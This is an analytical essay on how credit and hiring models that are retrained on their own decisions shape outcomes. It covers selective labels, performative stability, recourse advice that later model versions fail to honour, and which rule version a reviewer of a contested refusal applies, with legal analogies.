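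When outcomes are missing, some mistakes last much longer than others. Suppose a lender refuses any district where more than 10 per cent of borrowers default, and it starts with ten loans in each. If a bad district has no defaults among its first ten loans, the lender keeps lending there, loses money and soon corrects its mistake. If a good district, where only 5 per cent default, has two or more defaults among its first ten, the lender stops lending there and gets no more data. This happens to about 9 per cent of such districts by chance, and retraining won't fix it. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* describes the same problem, in which a lender's model never corrects its wrongful refusals. *Learning through Recourse under Censoring* adds that a lender which starts out refusing a whole group may go on refusing it forever.

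In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on accepted people can end as far from the stable model as the range of allowed models permits, even if nobody reacts to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan. Ninety per cent of applicants have x = −1 and ten per cent have x = 1, and the lender accepts anyone whose score θx is at least 0, where θ can't be negative. The best fit to everyone's outcomes is θ = 0, which accepts them all. But if θ starts slightly above 0, the lender accepts only people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ as high as it will go, and the lender keeps refusing the 90 per cent with x = −1, who would also have repaid.

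The example is artificial because the model cannot give both groups a high score. A more flexible model might avoid this problem, but it would be extrapolating to people the lender had never lent to.

Their remedy is to use the refused applicants' features, which the lender does have, and allow for the worst outcomes those people could plausibly have had. This keeps the retrained model within a known distance of the stable one. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants a round, this method came closer to the stable model than the other practical methods they tried. But the lender has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and it cannot learn this from accepted people alone. In one experiment, they estimate it by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

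Lenders have traditionally tried "reject inference", estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *The Illusion of Improvement*, by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), finds that these methods can make a model look better at each retraining while it gets worse at recognising defaulters. Figures from a German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) show how this can happen. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of them defaulted. A model that predicted repayment for everybody would be correct for 95.8 per cent of the accepted applicants but would identify no defaulters.

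Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose that lenders approve a fraction of the people they would otherwise refuse, to find out whether they repay. If LendingClub had done this for 3 per cent of its refusals in 2012, it would have made about 10,000 extra loans. Some would have gone to people who couldn't repay, which would have hurt them as well as the lender. But LendingClub would have learned which of these refusals would have been mistakes. Successful contests also supply some of the missing outcomes. If the toy applicant contests her refusal and gets the loan, the lender finds out whether she repays. However, people who contest decisions aren't a random sample of those refused.

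*Feedback Loops in Machine Learning* (Bauer, Heigl and colleagues, *Journal of the Association for Information Systems*, 2024) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about retraining. The study used real data to simulate a model making repeated decisions such as loan approvals, where the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Continuous updating could reduce discrimination over time and make the decisions more profitable. But people who could override the model could prevent it from correcting itself, and could even make an initially unbiased model discriminatory.

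This is consistent with the examples of models that get stuck. Updating can correct a bias only if the lender still accepts some people from the disadvantaged group, and an employee who turns those people down removes the evidence the model needs to correct itself. The finding raises a concern about laws that rely on human review, such as Colorado's, because each reviewer's decision also affects what the next version learns. But it comes from simulations, and a reviewer who mostly reverses wrongful refusals would have the opposite effect.

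### Measured effects in real systems

Most of the evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations, and the simulations assume how people respond to a model instead of measuring it. A few studies have looked for performative effects in systems that organisations use.

According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms*, one such study examined public schools in Wisconsin, which predict each pupil's chance of graduating and often intervene if it falls below a cut-off. The study found that pupils just below the cut-off were more likely to graduate than those just above it. These two groups should be nearly identical, so the difference is good evidence that the prediction changed what happened to them. This comparison doesn't measure the effect on pupils far from the cut-off. Farina and Perdomo also cite empirical examples from medicine and online search, but none from lending.

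Organisations could measure the effect themselves by assigning different predictions to comparable groups of people and checking whether the groups' outcomes differ. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose this method in *Actions Have Consequences*. They tried it on the Open Bandits dataset and calculated how many people such a test needs. In some settings, too few people are available to tell a performative system from an ordinary one.

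Suppose 10 per cent of a lender's borrowers default, and the lender wants to test whether a prediction of higher risk, with the higher interest rate that follows, changes the default rate by one percentage point. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs about 14,000 people in each group of the experiment, or fewer than 600 to detect a change of five points. The lender would also be charging some people more for the sake of the experiment, which may be hard to justify to them.

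An easier source of evidence is the record of past versions. If a lender has kept its old cut-offs and the scores of the people who faced them, it can check whether scores tended to rise after it raised the cut-off. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because both may have risen for some other reason, such as a growing economy.

### A stable model can be a bad one

The main objection to stability as a goal is that it only means a model fits the world it helped create. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data challenges them, even if a better model exists. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

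Suppose two districts have identical residents, and anyone in either district has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting at a low interest rate and a 30 per cent chance at a much higher one. A bank predicts that 10 per cent of borrowers in the first district will default and 30 per cent in the second, so it charges the first district the low rate and the second the high rate. Both predictions come true, and retraining gives the same model every time. The real complaint of a borrower in the second district is that the bank made the model accurate by overcharging her, so she would lose if she argued that it was inaccurate.

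Aiming for performative optimality would help here, but only because defaults are easier to predict at 10 per cent than at 30, so predicting 10 per cent for both districts gives a lower loss. If the high rate made 95 per cent of borrowers default, their outcomes would be easier still to predict, and the "optimal" model would assign everybody the high rate.

The toy lender's stable point is also bad, though less so. At the start, the cut-off was 500 and the average applicant scored 550. At the stable point, the cut-off and the average score are both 600. If the scores are spread evenly around their mean, the lender now refuses half of its applicants, and would keep refusing half however safe they all became.

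Defenders of stability can cite a proof by Perdomo and colleagues that the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. If people respond weakly, a stable model therefore can't be much worse than the best one. This answers the complaint about accuracy well, but not the one about fairness, because the optimal model may be unfair too. The bound also doesn't help in the second district, where the interest rate has a large effect.

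A better reply to the fairness objection is that organisations can choose what the loss measures. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss can reward good outcomes as well as accurate predictions. If the bank's loss penalised every default, whether or not the model had predicted it, the bank would want to charge both districts the low rate. But a stable model might not do so, however good the loss is, because retraining takes the current data as given. The bank would have to look for the optimal model, and the paper acknowledges that existing methods for finding one depend on strong assumptions about how people respond.

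Other researchers have changed the retraining itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one method that protects under-represented groups by training for the worst plausible mix of people instead of the average one, and another that prevents large changes between versions of the model. Both are still designed for stability, but the first also restricts which stable models are acceptable.

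Stability does have some value of its own, because people can plan around a rule that doesn't change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) note in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if a model remains stable when people follow its advice, the advice still works after retraining. When someone contests a refusal, a stable rule also makes it less important which version the reviewer applies, although the reviewer may repeat the same mistake. None of the replies does much for a group that a lender has never lent to, since even a method designed to protect that group needs repayment records from some of its members.

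## Advice to applicants that a later model does not honour

The hypothetical lender refuses a second applicant in month three. She also scores 560, but the debt on her file really is hers, so she has nothing to contest. The lender tells her that without the debt she would have scored 580, above the cut-off of 575, and received the loan. She spends two months paying it off and applies again in month five, but the cut-off is now 593.75 and the lender refuses her again.

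Researchers call recourse advice valid if a person who follows it then gets a favourable decision. Early methods checked this only against the model in use when they gave the advice, and by that test the advice she received was valid. It failed because other applicants were also raising their scores, which pushed up the cut-off while she was acting on it.

Advice can also fail without any such feedback, and researchers studied that simpler case first.

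### When the world changes in the meantime

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model and worked out advice for everyone it refused. They then trained a second model of the same type on data from a later period, from another place, or with errors corrected, and counted how many people the second model would refuse even after they had followed the advice. Each kind of change could make advice from the leading methods fail.

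They also proved that advice that requires a smaller change is more likely to fail, assuming that the model is equally likely to become stricter or more lenient. Most methods look for the smallest change that flips the decision, which leaves the person only just past the cut-off. An applicant who raises her score to 576 passes the toy lender's month-three cut-off but not the next one, while an applicant who reaches 600 passes in all five months.

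Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this into a method called ROAR. It looks for a change that would still work if the model shifted in the least helpful way within a chosen range:

x″ = argmin over x″ of max over δ of [ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)]

Here x stands for the person's present features and x″ for the recommended ones. M_δ is the model after a shift δ, and the loss ℓ measures how far that model is from a favourable decision. The cost of the change is c, and λ is the weight given to it. If the toy lender expected its cut-off to rise by up to 25 points, robust advice to the second applicant would be to gain 40 points instead of 15, which would have got her the loan in month five.

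Upadhyay and colleagues compared ROAR with ordinary counterfactual explanations on three datasets. These are the results for logistic regression, a simple type of scoring model, with cost measured as the total size of the changes:

| Data and what changed | Ordinary advice still valid | Its cost | ROAR advice still valid | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans, coding errors corrected | 54% | 1.02 | 94% | 3.13 |
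| Californian small-business loans, later period | 31% | 3.57 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Portuguese pupils, different school | 29% | 8.37 | 67% | 10.88 |

For the Californian loans, ROAR's advice seems both to require smaller changes from applicants and to be more reliable. But another standard method found advice that required a measured change of only 1.50, and 16 per cent of that advice still worked after the model was updated.

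Methods such as ROAR, which produce advice meant to stay valid after a model is retrained, can make unrealistic demands of applicants. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that with linear models, ROAR's advice required people to change at least half of their features, and the changes could be up to 30 times as large as those from the paper's own method. With a neural network, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data.

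Robust advice, which is designed to remain valid after the model is retrained, can also be unfair. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, show that it pushes people towards combinations of features that are already common among successful applicants, usually those from the majority. A self-taught programmer, for example, might have to get a formal degree. In most of the datasets they tested, more robust advice was associated with a wider gap between groups in "social burden", which is the average effort needed to follow the advice multiplied by the group's refusal rate.

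These methods guard against changes from outside. Buszydlik's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Quantifying the Endogenous Domain and Model Shifts Induced by the DiCE Generator*, simulated people following advice while the lender retrained its model on the results. Both the data and the model tended to shift, although nothing else had changed.

### When following the advice changes the model

König and colleagues worked out when advice stays valid despite the changes it causes. Their main example is a company that screens applicants for a software job. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree in software engineering, or are self-taught and very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. So the company could advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to be more active on GitHub.

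Studying for a degree teaches an applicant something and so helps make her qualified, while GitHub activity is mostly a sign that she is qualified. Skilled people tend to be active there, but activity alone doesn't make anyone skilled, and some tools generate daily contributions automatically. If many applicants use them, activity stops indicating skill, and a retrained model may give it no weight. Everyone who followed advice to increase their GitHub activity has then wasted the effort.

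Researchers call it gaming when a person changes a model's prediction without changing the outcome it predicts, and improvement when she changes the outcome as well. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a lending example of gaming, in which a person opens dummy credit card accounts to raise her credit score.

König and colleagues define advice as performatively valid if refitting the model never turns a yes into a no:

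L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x)

L̂(x) is the original decision for someone with features x, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. L̂ᵐ(x) is the decision of the best possible model fitted to a mixture of the original applicants and refused people who have followed the advice. The inequality must hold for everyone in the group concerned, whatever the proportions of the mixture. This is weaker than performative stability, because the model may change as long as it still accepts everyone it accepted before.

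The definition applies only when the cut-off is fixed, so it does not cover the toy lender, whose cut-off keeps rising. No choice of features would protect the lender's applicants from that rise.

To see when advice stays valid, imagine that you know an applicant's current features and want to predict whether she is qualified. Would it help to learn that she acquired some of them by following advice? If not, the refitted model has no reason to treat her differently from other people with the same features. König and colleagues prove that, provided no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, there are only two ways in which it could help:

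- **The advice changes a sign.** The applicant becomes more active on GitHub, so her activity says less about her skill than other people's does.
- **The decision or the advice depends on a sign.** The applicant changes only a cause, such as her education, but the company chose her for this advice because of her low GitHub activity, and that tells you something about her.

Another of their examples shows that even a little gaming can do damage. A closed psychiatric ward decides whether a patient may spend a day outside by adding a long-term score to the score from a quick examination that morning. Higher scores are better, and the patient may go out if the total is at least zero. A patient with a long-term score of −1 and an examination score of 0 is refused. The advice that requires the least effort is to give better answers in the examination and score 1.

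Among patients who honestly score −1 and 1, half are well enough to go out. Rehearsed answers carry no information, so a patient who gives them can be judged only on her long-term score, which puts her chance of being well enough at 16 per cent. Mixing any rehearsed answers with the honest ones therefore brings the group's chance below 50 per cent, and the best refitted model refuses everyone with those two scores, including the honest patients. Even a few rehearsed answers are enough, because the advice that required the least change put people exactly at the approval threshold.

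### Why advice to change a cause can fail too

It would be convenient if a company could avoid all this by recommending only real improvements. König and colleagues give a counterexample.

Half of the applicants for a job have a degree. Applicants also differ in autonomy, which the company can't observe and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone without a degree is qualified if her autonomy is above 0.55, while with a degree 0.45 is enough. Among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are active on GitHub. Everybody with a degree is active. The company accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified:

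| Degree | Active on GitHub | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 100% | Accept |
| Yes | Yes | 55% | Accept |

The company advises the people it refuses to get a degree. The degree does make some of them qualified, but only those with autonomy above 0.45. Since everyone it refuses has autonomy of 0.55 or less, that is about 18 per cent of them. Afterwards, those who get the degree look exactly like everyone else who has one.

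Suppose that 20 out of every 100 degree holders in the next training data got their degree because of the advice. About 4 of those 20 are qualified, along with 44 of the other 80. That makes 48 qualified out of 100, so the new version refuses everyone with a degree, including the 80 who received no advice. By the same arithmetic, the model starts refusing degree holders once advice-followers make up more than about 14 per cent of them.

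The company could have foreseen the problem if it had asked how often a degree helps the kind of people it refuses. But if it knew only a degree's average effect on applicants, it would expect 55 per cent of them to become qualified and would keep recommending it. Without further assumptions, the only sure remedy is a decision model that ignores signs, which may be much less accurate.

König and colleagues identify two assumptions, either of which makes advice safe again as long as it changes only causes.

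One assumption is that the unobserved influences are new each time. On the psychiatric ward, these might be the weather and the choice of examination questions, so a patient's bad luck on Monday doesn't help predict their luck on Tuesday. The assumption is hard to believe for loans, because much of what a lender can't see, such as how careful a borrower is with money, will hardly change in a few months.

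The other assumption is that people's features reveal the same thing about the unobserved influences before and after they act. Suppose qualification equals education plus autonomy, and GitHub activity equals qualification plus luck. Subtracting education from activity then always leaves autonomy plus luck. If someone with little autonomy gets a degree, her activity will still be low for a person with a degree, and the new model can take that into account. In the counterexample it can't, because every degree holder is active. The assumption holds for many models built from sums or products, but a company would need to know a good deal about its applicants to be sure it held for them.

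### Testing three kinds of advice

König and colleagues then compared counterfactual explanations with two other methods. Causal recourse looks for the easiest action likely to get the applicant accepted, taking into account how changing one feature affects others. Improvement-focused causal recourse looks for the easiest action likely to make the applicant qualified.

They used five simulated settings, which differed in the formulas connecting causes, qualification and signs, and one based on real data about first-year college grades. Each setting had one cause and one sign. After refused applicants had followed the advice, the researchers refitted the model on a mixture in which a third of the records came from such people. They then checked how many others who had followed the advice the new model would accept. The table gives the change in the acceptance rate, in percentage points, averaged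 over ten runs:

| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −90 to −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | −1 | −1 to −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −79 to −81 | 0 |

The ranges cover two versions of causal recourse, one that knows the exact formulas and one that knows only which features influence which.

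Improvement-focused advice did better than the theory guarantees, since three of the simulated settings don't satisfy the theory's assumption about what features reveal. But the researchers deliberately made the sign easier to change than the cause so that the other two methods would recommend changing the sign. The large drops therefore show what happens when advice targets signs, not how often real advice does so. The college setting is also less realistic than it sounds, because König and colleagues used the real grades to fit a simple linear model and then simulated the students' responses. To recommend improvements, a lender also has to know what makes people repay, which is harder to find out than what predicts repayment.

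### When there are only so many places

Real improvement may still not be enough if the organisation can accept only a limited number of people. Suppose a company has 50 jobs and tells 20 refused applicants what they would need to match the weakest of the 50 people it accepted. All 20 do it. If everyone applies in the next round, 70 people who meet that standard will compete for 50 jobs, and 20 of them will be refused.

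Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users*, used one artificial dataset and two credit datasets to simulate many rounds of applications and retraining. In each round, some refused people changed their features, the system accepted the half of the applicants with the highest scores, and the model retrained on the result. The models became stricter until they accepted hardly any applicants like the original ones. Even the most lenient model, a neural network, ended up accepting fewer than a fifth of them.

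The next version of the model rejected many of the people who had followed the advice. It rejected 31 to 34 per cent of them with logistic models, depending on the dataset, and 46 to 65 per cent with small neural networks. Part of the reason, which Liu and colleagues prove, is that a person who improves but is still rejected enters the training data as a negative example with better features than before. Such examples train the next model to reject people with those features.

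This depends on where the labels come from. In the simulations, the model learned from its own ranking rather than from how people would have turned out, much like an employer that records everyone it didn't hire as unsuitable. A lender that trains on repayments wouldn't record a good borrower as a bad one because she ranked 51st; it would have no outcome for her. The failure rates therefore don't apply to lending, but the problem of limited places does. The toy lender has that problem in another form, because it accepts only people who are at least average.

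Liu and colleagues suggest choosing partly at random among high scorers, with a preference for people who are unlike the others, and penalising large changes between versions of the model. With logistic models on one of the credit datasets, the two methods together cut the average effort of following the advice from 0.98 to 0.42, but the share of people whose advice failed rose from 34 to 43 per cent.

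### Whether a model has to keep rewarding gaming

A lender can object that it must be free to stop rewarding gaming. If dummy accounts raise people's scores and the lender keeps counting those accounts, it will lend to people who are no more likely to repay than before. Some will end up with debts they can't afford, and other borrowers may pay for the defaults through higher interest rates.

This objection is convincing as an argument about what the next version should look like, but less convincing against a person who did what the lender recommended. She wasn't looking for a loophole, and the lender was better placed than she was to know whether the change would make anyone a safer borrower. The objection also applies only to gaming. The second applicant paid off a real debt, so she probably is a safer borrower, and the lender can't refuse her on the ground that she tricked its model.

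A lender can avoid some of these conflicts by not rewarding gaming. Avasarala and colleagues propose designing the model and the advice together. Their method predicts how people will change their features in response to a model, how those changes will affect other features and the true outcome, and what the retrained model will look like. In simulations based on an artificial loan dataset and the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, models that allowed for these responses had lower losses than one that ignored them, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly.

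The method needs a causal map of the features. The outcomes in the Taiwanese data were scores from another model, not actual repayments. The mathematical guarantee is far too conservative to be of practical use, because it covers responses only up to a strength of about 0.00000001, while the simulations went up to 15. Retraining settled down at every strength tested on the Taiwanese data, but not at strengths of 5 and above on the artificial data.

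Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the work of keeping advice valid. Developers usually train several models before choosing one, so they could pick the one that honours the most past advice from those that are equally accurate. If a randomly chosen model has a chance p of honouring one person's advice, the chance that at least one of k models does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.5 and ten models, that is 99.9 per cent.

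The lender has to use the same model for everyone. If it has advised 20 people, and each model has an independent 50 per cent chance of honouring each person's advice, the best of ten models will honour the advice given to about 13 of them on average. Each person's chance therefore rises to about 67 per cent, whereas it would be 99.9 per cent if the lender could choose a different model for each person. Ganesh and colleagues chose a single model for everybody in their experiments on 39 datasets, and validity improved most where it had started neither very low nor very high. The benefit is also limited to one lender, while robust advice may help an applicant who goes to a different bank.

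This approach suits advice that would otherwise fail by chance, as with the flips between equally good models described earlier. It doesn't work for advice to game the system, such as opening dummy accounts. Once enough people have opened them, a model that favours applicants with such accounts becomes less accurate, and the lender would no longer consider it. The experiments didn't test this because nobody in the new training data had followed the advice. Selecting a better model therefore doesn't settle whether a lender should have to honour advice it now regrets.

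### What "you would have been accepted" promises

The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes the version of the model that made the decision. "Without this debt, you would have got the loan" remains true of the rule used in month three, however often the lender retrains the model.

When a lender tells an applicant that a smaller debt would have led to approval, the explanation is also advice, and so a forecast about a version of the model that may not exist yet. The lender may not know whether the forecast is true. König and colleagues advise organisations to recommend only changes that can make a person better qualified, and not to rely on standard counterfactual explanations to choose those changes.

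A lender shouldn't apply that rule when it explains past decisions. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know every feature that mattered, including those that are only signs of risk. If the lender had counted another person's credit enquiries against her, she would want to know, even though avoiding enquiries may not make anyone a safer borrower. A lender that left out all such features to avoid encouraging gaming would also hide mistakes.

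The lender can avoid the conflict by keeping explanation and advice separate. The letter suggested earlier, which gives the score, the cut-off and the effect of the debt, would explain the decision to either toy applicant. The lender could then add that the cut-off has been rising and may be higher next time. The applicant who really owes the money needs that warning before she spends two months' savings on reaching 580.

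## Which version of the rule a reviewer should apply

Once the lender removes the stranger's debt from her file, the first toy applicant scores 580. She passes the month-three cut-off of 575 but fails the month-five cut-off of 593.75. The reviewer who hears her case in month five could apply the version that refused her, the version in force now, or whichever of the two favours her, or could decide the case personally without using either.

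Part of the difficulty is that people contest decisions with different aims. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, note that a person may want to nullify a decision, which returns her to the position she was in before it, or to replace it with a different one. Nullifying is enough for a driver whose account a platform has closed, because the account reopens. For the toy applicant, it would only send the application back to the lender to decide again, presumably with a cut-off of 593.75. The choice of version therefore matters more to people who want something new than to people who want to keep what they had.

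### Who decides the second time

Wachter and colleagues describe four ways a controller could handle a challenge to a decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. They don't discuss versions of a rule, so the last column applies their scheme to a lender that updates its rule.

| Who makes the new decision | Can she contest the new decision under Article 22(3)? | Version used |
|---|---|---|
| A person who disregards the algorithm | No | None |
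| A person who considers the algorithm's assessment, her objections, or both | No | Whichever produced the assessment |
| The algorithm, after a person has checked the inputs and processing | Yes | Whichever the lender runs |
| The algorithm alone | Yes | Whichever the lender runs |

Someone contesting a decision loses the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR when a person decides, because the article covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Wachter and colleagues, writing before the GDPR applied, thought it unclear which review procedure would prevail.

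Software normally runs the current version unless someone loads an old one. If the algorithm makes the new decision, the toy applicant will probably face the 593.75 cut-off even though nobody chose to apply it. Her right to contest the second refusal doesn't help much, because if that takes another two months, the cut-off will have risen to about 598.4.

### The version that applied then

The argument for using 575 has four steps:

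1. The applicant is contesting the refusal of month three.
2. In month three, the lender accepted everyone who scored 575 or more.
3. With a correct file she would have scored 580, so only the mistake about the debt kept her from getting the loan.
4. Whoever makes a mistake should put the other person where she would have been without it.

Nobody disputes the facts here, so the argument depends on the duty to put the applicant where she would have been without the mistake. She would now be one of the borrowers who scored 580 in month three and have had their money for two months. The lender will object that it can't be expected to lend to her when it would refuse an identical stranger today, but she should be compared with those borrowers, whose loans it doesn't call in when it raises its cut-off.

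The duty doesn't always require a loan. If she borrowed 10,000 euros elsewhere at 9 per cent instead of 6, the mistake costs her about 300 euros in the first year, and the lender could pay her the difference. Compensation works less well if nobody else would lend to her.

American administrative law offers an analogy, although it binds government agencies and not private lenders. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court reviewed an order about the reorganisation of a utility company. The company's managers had bought preferred shares while the plans were before the Commission. Other holders of these shares would get stock in the new company, but the Commission allowed the managers only their purchase price plus 4 per cent interest. It based this on principles of fairness from earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court found that those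 decisions didn't support the order. The Commission also defended the order by citing its own experience of reorganisations, but the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had originally given.

The Court explained the purpose of this rule more fully in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, saying it was unlawful. Nine months later, a new secretary added policy reasons. The Court refused to consider them because it wanted agencies to be accountable for the reasons they act on, and people and courts not to have to "chase a moving target". The toy applicant has the same problem if the lender defends its month-three refusal with a cut-off it adopted two months later.

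But the same cases help the lender. An agency that loses can "deal with the problem afresh" by making a new decision for new reasons, as long as it follows the procedure for new decisions. After its defeat in 1943, the Commission reached the same result with new reasoning, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947). By analogy, the lender would have to admit that its month-three refusal was wrong, but could then refuse her again under the month-five rule. She would at least get a new notice with new reasons, which she could challenge.

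*Chenery Unmasked*, a law article, argues that the Court was wrong to make the rule categorical, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible. Suppose the lender discovers in month four that the applicant forged a payslip in month two. It would be odd to make the reviewer ignore the forgery. But the forgery is a fact about her application that predates the refusal, whereas the 593.75 cut-off came later, so a reviewer can accept late evidence about the old case without accepting a later rule.

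Applying the old version also requires the lender to have kept it and the old inputs. If the lender has deleted them, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982) suggests one solution. Two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine, but the samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them tested independently. The court overturned the dismissals. That remedy could give the controllers their jobs back, but overturning a loan refusal doesn't produce a loan. For the toy applicant, the equivalent would be to presume that she would have passed unless the lender can show otherwise.

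### The version in force now

The lender can argue for 593.75 as follows:

1. The lender would be making the loan now and bearing the risk from now on.
2. It must be free to change its rule when conditions change.
3. Its current rule is its best judgment of whom to lend to.
4. So a reviewer who orders a loan should apply the current rule.

Organisations do need to keep updating their systems. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that without updates, these systems would fit a changing world less and less well. But a reviewer can apply the old version to an old refusal while the lender applies the new one to today's applicants.

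The current rule may not be the lender's best judgment of her. The toy lender's model hasn't changed, so a score of 580 presumably means about the same chance of repayment as it did in month three, unless many people have learned to game it. The cut-off rose because other applicants raised their scores. The lender was willing to lend to people with 580 points two months ago and has learned nothing new about them.

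The lender could draw on the 1943 *Chenery* judgment to argue that its refusal was the right result for the wrong reason. The Court noted that an appeal court upholds a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, because sending the case back to reach the same result would be wasteful. But the lender's refusal is the right result only if the month-five cut-off applies to the applicant, which is the point in dispute. The Court also declined to apply this rule to agencies where the decision depends on a judgment that only the agency may make.

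Applying the current rule would also reward the lender for delaying the hearing.

### Whichever version favours her

A more generous reviewer could accept the applicant if either version would, on the grounds that the lender made the mistake and she shouldn't bear the risk that its rule changed in the meantime. And if the newer version would accept someone the old one refused, the lender no longer believes the refusal was right.

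Criminal law provides the analogy. Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a court can't impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. If the law later sets a lighter penalty, the court must apply the lighter one. A state that has decided a shorter sentence is enough has little reason to impose the longer one.

However, a refused loan isn't a punishment, and leniency does more harm here. Suppose each version wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the people who would default, and the two versions' mistakes are unrelated. A lender that accepts everyone whom either version accepts will lend to 19 per cent of the people who would default, and some of them would end up with debts they can't pay. Also, only people who contest would benefit, since everyone else has to be accepted by one particular version.

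For the toy applicant, this approach gives the same result as the old version, because the cut-offs only rise. The results could differ if the cut-offs fell. Suppose the second applicant, who really owes the debt and scored 560, contests her refusal after the lender has lowered its cut-off to 550. The refusal was correct by the old rule, and she doesn't need a reviewer to get a loan, because she can apply again. Someone who paid a fine or lost three months of benefits can't recover the money by applying again. The criminal-law rule therefore fits penalties and past payments much better than new loans.

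### A fresh human decision

A reviewer could set aside both versions of the rule and decide the applicant's case afresh, as some appeal bodies do, instead of looking for mistakes in the first decision. The argument for this is that both cut-offs are only crude ways to predict whether she will repay, and a person can consider evidence neither version used, such as years of rent receipts.

A reviewer who estimates an applicant's chance of repaying still needs a standard for how high it must be. An 88 per cent chance might have been enough in month three and not in month five. The reviewer has to choose one of the lender's attitudes to risk or invent another. Either choice sets an unwritten cut-off, and two reviewers could easily set different ones.

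The difficulty disappears if the dispute is about a past fact, such as whether someone let her flat to tourists.

A fresh decision also becomes more attractive as the old version ages. In *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, Delacroix (2022) asks why a system that people can interpret today might be harder to interpret in five or ten years. One reason is that society changes, so what the system learned from one year's people may be useless for the next year's. Another is that people can lose the ability to continually restate and revise what they value, which is how they challenge decisions. Delacroix wants systems whose outputs people can still contest in five years, and calls the features this requires "ensemble contestability".

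COHUBICOL's *Keep the Change*, another legal scholar's account of Delacroix's argument, describes the worry that people's "normative muscles" will waste away if automated systems leave no room for hesitation and interpretation. A reviewer who only reruns old versions gets little practice in judging whether a rule was good.

SCHUFA's new score, for example, gives credit enquiries only about half the weight they had in its old score for banks. A reviewer who applies the old version in 2028 will still have to penalise someone heavily for shopping around for credit. The reviewer can use the old version to check whether SCHUFA followed its own rule, but not whether the rule was fair. Delacroix's concern is with changes over years, so it gives the toy lender no reason to prefer a cut-off that is two months newer.

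### Three harder cases

The toy applicant's case is relatively easy because nothing was wrong with the old version and the lender can still make the loan. The table shows how each approach works when those conditions don't hold.

| Approach | The old version was discriminatory | The new version is clearly more accurate | The benefit has gone to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version that applied then | Repeats the discrimination | May lead to a loan that she probably can't repay | Shows whether she should have had it |
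| Version in force now | Avoids the old discrimination but may refuse her for new reasons | Gives the best forecast but leaves the mistake without a remedy | Treats her as a candidate for the next place |
| Whichever favours her | Accepts her if the new version does | Keeps an approval that the lender has reason to doubt | Can produce more winners than places |
| Fresh human decision | Can disregard the tainted score | Can take the forecast into account | Can't create another place |

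Suppose the month-three model took 20 points from everyone over 55, and the applicant is 60. With this deduction, her corrected file scores 560 instead of 580, so she fails an exact rerun because of her age. The reviewer should keep the old cut-off but remove the deduction, which means applying a rule the lender never used. The deduction is easy to remove if the model is a table of points. If the model is a neural network, the lender would have to retrain it without age, and other features, such as the age of her oldest account, might still act as proxies for it. The lender could instead apply the old cut-off to the new, fair model's score, but only if the old and new scores use the same scale, which SCHUFA's don't.

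Suppose the old version was lawful, but the lender has since retrained the model and the new version refuses her even with a correct file. In the earlier example of a large gain in accuracy with little churn, the newer version was right in 92 per cent of the decisions that flipped. If that rate holds for refusals like hers, she probably wouldn't repay. The month-three refusal was still a mistake by the lender's own standards, but a loan could now leave her worse off, and a reviewer could reasonably withhold it. The lender should have to prove the gain in accuracy.

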